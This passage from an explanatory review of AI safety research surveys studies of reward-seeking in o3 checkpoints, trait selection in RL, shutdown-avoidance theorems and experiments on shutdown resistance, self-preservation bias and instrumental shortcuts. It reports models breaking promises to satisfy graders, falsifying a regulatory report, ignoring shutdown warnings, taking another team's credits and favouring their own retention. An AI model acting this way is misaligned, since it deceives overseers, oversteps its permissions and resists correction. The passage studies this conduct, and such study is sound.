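The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style questions, six pairings of four parties and two directions. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which was a control because it should matter little to a programmer. The researchers tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

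On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, no matter which party it disagreed with. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they probably weren't just better at absorbing documents, which should have affected every conflict. None of the other explanations the researchers looked at accounted for the trend, including the possibility that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to recall the documents. The increase was clear on short programming tasks and on a task involving a promise, but results were mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

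In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete its assignment without the tool. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. The table compares how often each copy broke the promise with the predictions of three simple optimality models.

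| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if the model wants the grader's approval | 100% | 0% |
| Prediction if it wants what the leadership wants | 0% | 100% |
| Prediction if it only wants to finish the task | 100% | 100% |
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

None of the three predictions is close for the early checkpoint. The late checkpoint behaves much like a model that wants the grader's approval. Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the model's odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to regulators.

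Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the 87% rate in the table. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed its behavior little, and nearly all of the difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A plausible explanation is that it already assumed graders reward finishing the task.

Someone who only read the models' reasoning would have missed most of this change. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two checkpoints mentioned a grader in 30–32% of transcripts.

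Training models to cheat on tests also made them follow the grader's preferences more. In gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred way of writing lists from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, it raised the shift from 2 to 15 points, so learning to cheat doesn't always come with a strong general tendency to follow graders' preferences.

The researchers also describe Anthropic's finding that its Claude Fable 5 model internally distinguished environments that were easy to cheat in from those that weren't, and that this distinction grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. Some of the model's reward therefore depended on its representing the grader, which Turner's account allows but doesn't require.

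### How far the o3 result goes

All four o3 checkpoints came from one training run, so they count as a single example of what reinforcement learning tends to do. In a first attempt to find another, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no increase in reward-seeking. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3. The result could mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking, or that the method doesn't work as well on Olmo.

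The released version of o3 might also behave differently, because these checkpoints had no safety training. A model can seek reward in one setting and not in another. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where graders are unusually easy to notice.

The experiment also can't show why a model sides with the grader. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval only because a low score would lead engineers to change its goals. Both kinds of model behave alike while someone is grading them, but when nobody is, the second kind is free to pursue its other goals. Reward can't predict what the first kind will do then either, because no action earns more approval than another. Reward-seeking therefore makes a model easier to predict only when the model thinks a grader is present and the modeler knows what the model believes the grader wants.

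### How traits spread during training

The o3 result doesn't explain why the drift toward the grader happened. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a general framework for such questions in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. A trait could be anything from a writing style to a habit of reasoning about graders.

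The approach resembles population genetics, where biologists work out why a trait becomes more common from one generation to the next. A standard tool there is the Price equation:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

In biology, $z$ is an individual's trait, $w$ is its number of offspring, and $\Delta z$ is the difference between its offspring's trait and its own. Bars denote averages over the population. The first term measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The second measures changes in the trait between parent and offspring.

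*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to reinforcement learning. A model's possible responses take the place of individuals, and $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. If $z$ is 1 for responses that show a trait and 0 for the rest, $\bar z$ is the probability that the model shows the trait. Training doesn't change whether a given response shows the trait, so $\Delta z$ is zero and only the selection term remains.

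Suppose a share $p$ of responses show the trait, they earn $d$ more reward on average than the rest, and each update multiplies a response's probability by $1 + \eta(r - \bar r)$, where $r$ is its reward. The equation then becomes

$$\Delta p = \eta\, p(1-p)\, d.$$

If 20% of a model's responses reason about the grader and earn 0.7 points on average, while the others earn 0.5, one update with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the share to about 20.3%. If no response ever reasons about the grader, $p$ is zero and training can't select for such reasoning.

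The equation also shows how much a grader's mistakes matter. Suppose a model seeks reward in 1% of its responses and does what the user asked in the rest, and only the grader's mistakes make the two kinds of response differ in score. If those mistakes give reward-seeking an average advantage of 0.01 points, reward-seeking takes about 4,600 updates to reach half of all responses. With an advantage of 0.2 points, it takes about 230. With a perfect grader, the advantage is zero and the share stays at 1%.

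Training can make a trait more common even if the trait does not increase reward. In one experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking* used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, to train a simple policy that stored a probability for each action. Reward depended on the quality of each action, and the trait was only correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Geneticists use the term *hitchhiking* when a gene with no effect on survival spreads because it is near a useful one. A model could similarly come to mention graders more often because its better answers happen to mention them. This is one reason why experiments that change a model's beliefs are more informative than counts of what it says.

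Neural networks differ from genes in that an update after one response also changes the probabilities of many others, because they all depend on the same weights. Reasoning about graders might therefore increase on tasks where it has never earned any reward. The Price equation still holds in such cases, but researchers have to measure $w$ because they can no longer infer it from the reward.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. The drift toward the grader in o3 is consistent with this hypothesis, but the o3 experiment doesn't test it because it varied the amount of training, not its diversity. A direct test would train copies of one model for equally long on 10, 100 or 1,000 environments, then change their beliefs about the grader and see which copies followed the grader.

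## From a learned goal to power-seeking in trained systems

The power-seeking theorems count reward functions whether or not training could produce them as an agent's goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only goals that fit the agent's training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward for each state, and acts optimally for it during training. The goals that meet this condition form the *training-compatible goal set*, which in CoinRun includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

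### Four rooms and a shutdown bay

Suppose engineers train the delivery robot in one building and then move it to another, where every place is new to it. As in the earlier example, the robot can go left to the shutdown bay or right through a hall, but the hall now leads to four rooms instead of three. The robot collects the bay's reward only once, because it then shuts down, but it collects a room's reward at every step it stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward in the hall, staying in a room is worth nine times as much as entering the bay if both have the same reward.

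One possible goal gives a reward of 100 for the bay and 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the rooms, with 1 for the kitchen. The best room is worth 36, less than the bay's 100, so the robot shuts down. A second goal swaps the rewards for the bay and the kitchen. The kitchen is now worth 900 and the bay 1, so the robot goes to the kitchen. Both goals fit the robot's training equally well because it visited neither place in training.

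The same swap works with each of the other three rooms, so each compatible goal that makes the robot shut down yields four that make it avoid shutdown. No two shutdown goals yield the same one, so at least 4/5 of the compatible goals make the robot avoid shutdown. With $n$ rooms, the share is at least $n/(n+1)$.

In this example, the robot avoids shutdown in 80% of cases, because the bay has the 100 in 24 of the 120 ways to arrange the five rewards. But if the rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the robot avoids shutdown in all 120, because the best room is worth 36 even when the bay has the 5.

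Training doesn't affect this calculation because it restricts the rewards of places the robot has visited, while the swaps involve only places it hasn't. A robot with completely random goals would therefore also avoid shutdown at least 80% of the time. Critics of the earlier theorems objected that engineers don't choose rewards at random. That objection still applies to Krakovna and Kramar's result unless training leaves the rewards of new places effectively random.

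### How well the assumptions fit real training

The proof requires the robot to have a goal and to pursue it optimally in a place it has never seen. A robot that had learned only to turn left at forks would go to the bay, however many rooms there were on the right. Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that the result is analytic, not experimental, and that it assumes the agent acquires some goal. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. Brown and Young's maze agents had fairly consistent preferences, but the largest Gemma 2 model often failed to act on its own calculations.

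Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. The proof needs only the slightly weaker assumption that a goal and its swapped versions are equally likely. Thorstad interprets such counts as claims about what would have happened if engineers had designed or trained the agent slightly differently. But a slightly different training run needn't swap the values of a shutdown bay and a kitchen.

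A preference for simple goals could change the answer in either direction. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that the robot learns it, and that swapping the rewards makes a shutdown goal $c$ bits longer. The guaranteed share that avoids shutdown is then

$$\frac{4}{4 + 2^c}.$$

This is 80% when $c = 0$, 33% when the swap adds three bits, and 97% when it saves three. "Deliver parcels" and "Do what the latest message asks" are both simple goals, but the first gives the robot a reason to avoid the bay, while the second makes it shut down on request. To predict the robot's behavior, engineers would need to know which simple goals fit its training, and the number of rooms would matter much less.

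Including shutdown in training also changes the answer. Suppose the robot has learned to go to the bay instead of to any of $m$ familiar rooms. Every compatible goal must then assign shutdown a higher value than those rooms, and swapping the bay's reward with a new room's may produce a goal that no longer fits the training. If all orderings of the places' total values that meet this constraint are equally likely, the share of compatible goals that favor avoiding shutdown in the new building is $4/(m+5)$, or 57% after training with two familiar rooms and 27% after training with ten. Such training can still fail to generalize. For instance, if a technician was always watching during training, the robot might have learned to shut down only when someone is watching.

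The proof also assumes that the robot can't get from the new building to any place it knows. It doesn't need this assumption, because a door back to a familiar depot could only give the robot another reason to stay on. It does need the robot to have been unable to reach the new building during training. Otherwise, a goal that assigned 100 to the new kitchen would have made it optimal to go there during training, and the robot's training behavior wouldn't fit that goal. For language models, shutdown is hardly a new idea, because their training data includes a great deal of text about people switching off machines.

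The assumption that rewards are never negative affects whether the robot shuts down. If the five rewards are instead −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5, choosing a room gives a total of −9 or lower, while choosing the bay gives −5 or higher, so the robot shuts down in all 120 arrangements. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the choices of an agent that will run forever whatever it does, but it can reverse a choice when one option ends the rewards. Engineers often include negative rewards, such as a penalty for each step, and nobody knows which outcomes would count as negative under a learned goal.

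Finally, the discount factor must be high enough for a long stay in a room to outweigh a single visit to the bay. It has to be above 0.5 in this building, and above about 0.89 for a room that takes 20 steps to reach. The relevant discount factor is the one in the learned goal, which may differ from the one engineers used in training.

### Three causes of the same behavior

A system can avoid shutdown without having a goal that shutdown would frustrate. *Model Incrimination* argues more generally that a worrying action can have a harmless cause, such as confusion, so behavior alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned. Besides confusion, power-seeking behavior has at least three possible causes.

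A trained system's resistance to shutdown can come from planning, imitation or a habit reinforced by training. In planning, the system predicts that shutdown would stop it from achieving something and acts to prevent that. In imitation, a language model may act like the characters who fight to survive in the human writing it learned from, some of which are fictional computers. In the case of habit, a model that has often earned reward by getting past error messages and stalled programs may treat a shutdown notice as one more obstacle.

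| Cause | Shutdown would have worse consequences | Instructions clearly put shutdown first | Resisting would achieve nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning toward a goal | More resistance, but only if the goal has more to lose | Compliance if the goal is to do as told | Resistance stops |
| Imitation of text | More resistance if the scene becomes more dramatic | Compliance if the prompt now suggests an obedient character | Little change if the scene reads the same |
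| Reinforced habit | Little change | Compliance if training also rewarded following such instructions | Resistance continues |

Clear instructions can produce compliance under all three causes, so making resistance useless is a better way to detect planning. The causes can also combine, since training can reinforce planning.

### Clearer instructions

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research gave 13 leading language models a series of math problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's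 rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad doesn't find the original result surprising, because the models had a task to finish and nothing indicated that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also objects that this was one study of one task in which nothing serious was at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained after the first instruction came from a single model.

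Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a much stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if its very next action was to ask for the next problem. Trying to submit its answers early counted as a failure. With no advance instruction about shutdown, the model complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes. Adding an instruction to the prompt to allow shutdown raised compliance to 84%. In the remaining episodes, the model's written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

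The researchers then clarified that shutdown took priority over the problems and explained how to comply. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one. Compliance was also 100% under the original instructions if the shutdown request came after the model had submitted its answers. o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under the clarified instructions, with 500 episodes in each condition.

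A model that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted more when it faced replacement, and it should have had the same reason to resist after finishing the problems as before. A model planning to complete its task has no reason to resist more when it faces replacement, or to resist once it has finished. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes implies a failure rate below about 0.3% in that exact setup. But Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, including in 89% of the failures that followed an advance instruction to comply. If it didn't treat being wiped as a real possibility, the replacement threat was a weak test.

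A commenter on the post argued that the models had recognized that staying on was useful but had given more weight to explicit instructions. The commenter thought the same reasoning would lead a more capable system to seek power, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful form of power-seeking. One of the researchers replied that the experiment gives evidence only that the models stop a shutdown to finish the current task, not that they have a general tendency to preserve themselves.

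They disagree more about what more capable models will do than about the experiment. The results fit either planning toward an assigned task or a trained habit of finishing tasks, although the variety of things Gemini tried, such as saving its results or inspecting the shutdown script, makes a fixed habit less likely. The experiment can't show how far such planning extends beyond the assigned task. The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even when the Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's prompts in its own version of the test.

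### Usefulness and stakes

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied the instructions, the stakes and the usefulness of power separately. They gave ten models seven tasks that a company might assign to an AI assistant, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget or saving a training run that was about to end. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or interfering with the shutdown controls. Each model attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. A program checked what the model had done to the computer, so the results mostly didn't depend on how anyone interpreted the model's reasoning.

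| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline, with a vague policy on the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
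| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The models took the shortcut far more often when it helped them finish the task, and describing the task as critical made no detectable difference. Because the baseline had only four cases, the experiment could have missed a doubling of the shortcut rate from higher stakes, but it would have detected an effect as large as that of blocking the official procedure. This pattern is more consistent with planning to finish the task than with imitating a dramatic story.

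A habit of looking for a workaround whenever the official procedure fails could produce much the same pattern. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed 83 of the cases by reading the records, and in 89% of those the model had tried the official procedure first. To separate planning from this habit, researchers could block the official procedure and offer a workaround that visibly wouldn't help. A planner should ignore the workaround, while a model with the habit might try it anyway.

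The models also differed more than one would expect from the theorem. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut in 168 runs each. In one blocked budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. All of these models could see, or could easily have found out, that the shortcut would work, so the difference probably lies in what their training taught them to do about it. In a small follow-up, giving the Gemini models an approved way to report being stuck cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18.

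*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found much less sensitivity to usefulness. The team, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, where a model might, for example, hide a message recommending that the company discontinue it. They varied 12 features independently and collected about 629,000 samples. Six features, such as a threat to replace the model, should matter to a strategic agent. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant material, mostly shouldn't, though this group also included direct instructions about how to behave. The two groups explained about equal amounts of the misbehavior.

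Giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with the humans' goals, had some of the largest effects on misbehavior, and 92% of the clear effects were increases. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Whether the misbehavior would work had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models responded more to prominent features of the story than to consequences. They caution that they described the chances of success more subtly than the threats and conflicts, so the models may not have detected them.

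The two studies may also have measured different kinds of usefulness. In *Instrumental Choices*, the shortcut helped the model do what a user had asked. In the UK study, the misbehavior often served the model itself or a goal that conflicted with what people wanted. Both results would be correct if models plan quite well for their assigned tasks but much less for their own survival, which is possible.

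Some of what the UK team counted as misbehavior was also mild. In one scenario, recent Claude models often responded to a goal conflict by holding back an email the user had requested and asking the user for clarification, which may just be caution. They almost always sent the email when there was no conflict. The first versions of the team's scenarios typically produced no misbehavior, so the researchers had to revise them until some appeared. Their results are therefore better evidence about what changes the rate of misbehavior than about how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

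### Playing a part

Imitation is easier to detect when a test changes the model's role but not the facts. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) told each of 23 models that it was the current system and asked whether to replace it with a candidate that scored up to five percentage points higher on average. They then told the same model that it was the candidate and showed it the same scores. They counted a model as self-preserving if it recommended keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second.

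Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering. The reversals were most common when the candidate was only slightly better, so a wrong choice made little difference, as is true of many errors that animals make.

A debater who always argued for the assigned side would score 100% on this test without caring who won. Migliarini and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced the effect, from 70% to 38% in gpt-oss-20b and from 86% to 42% in Qwen3-8B. If the models were planning to survive, more reasoning should have strengthened the effect or left it unchanged. The decrease fits a model that first argues for its assigned role and then, with more reasoning, recognizes what the scores imply. It would also occur if longer reasoning made a model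 more likely to recognize that it is being tested.

Models sometimes protect other models too, a behavior that researchers at the University of California call peer preservation (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggest that models may be reproducing patterns from human data, in which people protect loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A system planning only for its own survival would have no reason to protect another model unless that model could help it survive.

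### Following one model through training

If reinforcement learning makes systems plan toward goals, it might also make them seek power more. He et al. (2025) built InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks, to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The tasks cover behaviors such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and pretending to be aligned. Comparing finished models from different companies can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in many other ways.

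Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by giving the benchmark to 16 saved versions of the same model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Its developers had trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program could verify. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the behavior in question, and a Gemini model judged the same responses to check GPT-4o's judgments.

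| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental behavior | Agreement between the judges |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 75% |
| After better and worse answers | 38.2% | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 78% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 88% |

The largest increase between the main stages came from training on preferences, before reinforcement learning began. The rate peaked early in reinforcement learning and ended well below where it had started. Between the first row and the last, the behavior disappeared on 13 tasks and appeared on three. A split this uneven would have about a 2% chance of occurring if changes in either direction were equally likely. The rate for the 32-billion-parameter version also fell, from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end. The peak at step 200 is less certain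 because the two judges disagreed about almost half of the responses at that step.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking answers to math and coding problems gives a model little direct incentive to gather resources or preserve itself. They add that training may have made such responses rarer without removing whatever produces them. The later versions may also have been cut off before they reached a plan, because the researchers limited each response to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and models trained in this way often learn to reason at length.

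The benchmark also scores what a model writes, which can differ from what it would do. One prompt describes an AI organizing a climate conference and asks for steps "that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that answers with a sneaky plan may only be doing what the prompt suggests. The result is still evidence against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking, but it provides little evidence about training on long tasks in which resources or continued operation would earn more reward.

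### A wrong goal or noise

A system that steadily pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same problem many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. If the right answer is 0, a model that always answers 3 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same error, all from variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*.

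The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

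In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to copy the steps of an optimization algorithm. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

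This is good evidence against an assumption that Krakovna and Kramar's proof requires, that a capable model acts as a consistent optimizer over long tasks. It is weaker evidence about whether models learn wrong goals. A model usually fails a physics question because the question is hard, and its training rewarded the right answer, so a wrong goal had little chance to show. Hägele and colleagues say that the training objectives for their tasks were not meaningfully misspecified, but they worry that where an objective is misspecified, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models improve.

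The measure can also make rare planning look like noise. Suppose a model should never resist shutdown, but resists with probability $p$ in a particular situation. Its expected squared error is $p$, of which $p^2$ comes from bias and $p(1-p)$ from variance, so variance's share is $1-p$. A model that resists 2% of the time therefore counts as 98% incoherent, even if it planned carefully every time it resisted.

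The same formula applies to o3's broken promises. When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, the rate of broken promises rose from 40% at the early checkpoint to 87% at the late one. If we treat all attempts at each checkpoint as repeats of one situation, incoherence fell from 60% to 13%. On that task, more reinforcement learning made the model's misbehavior more common and more consistent.
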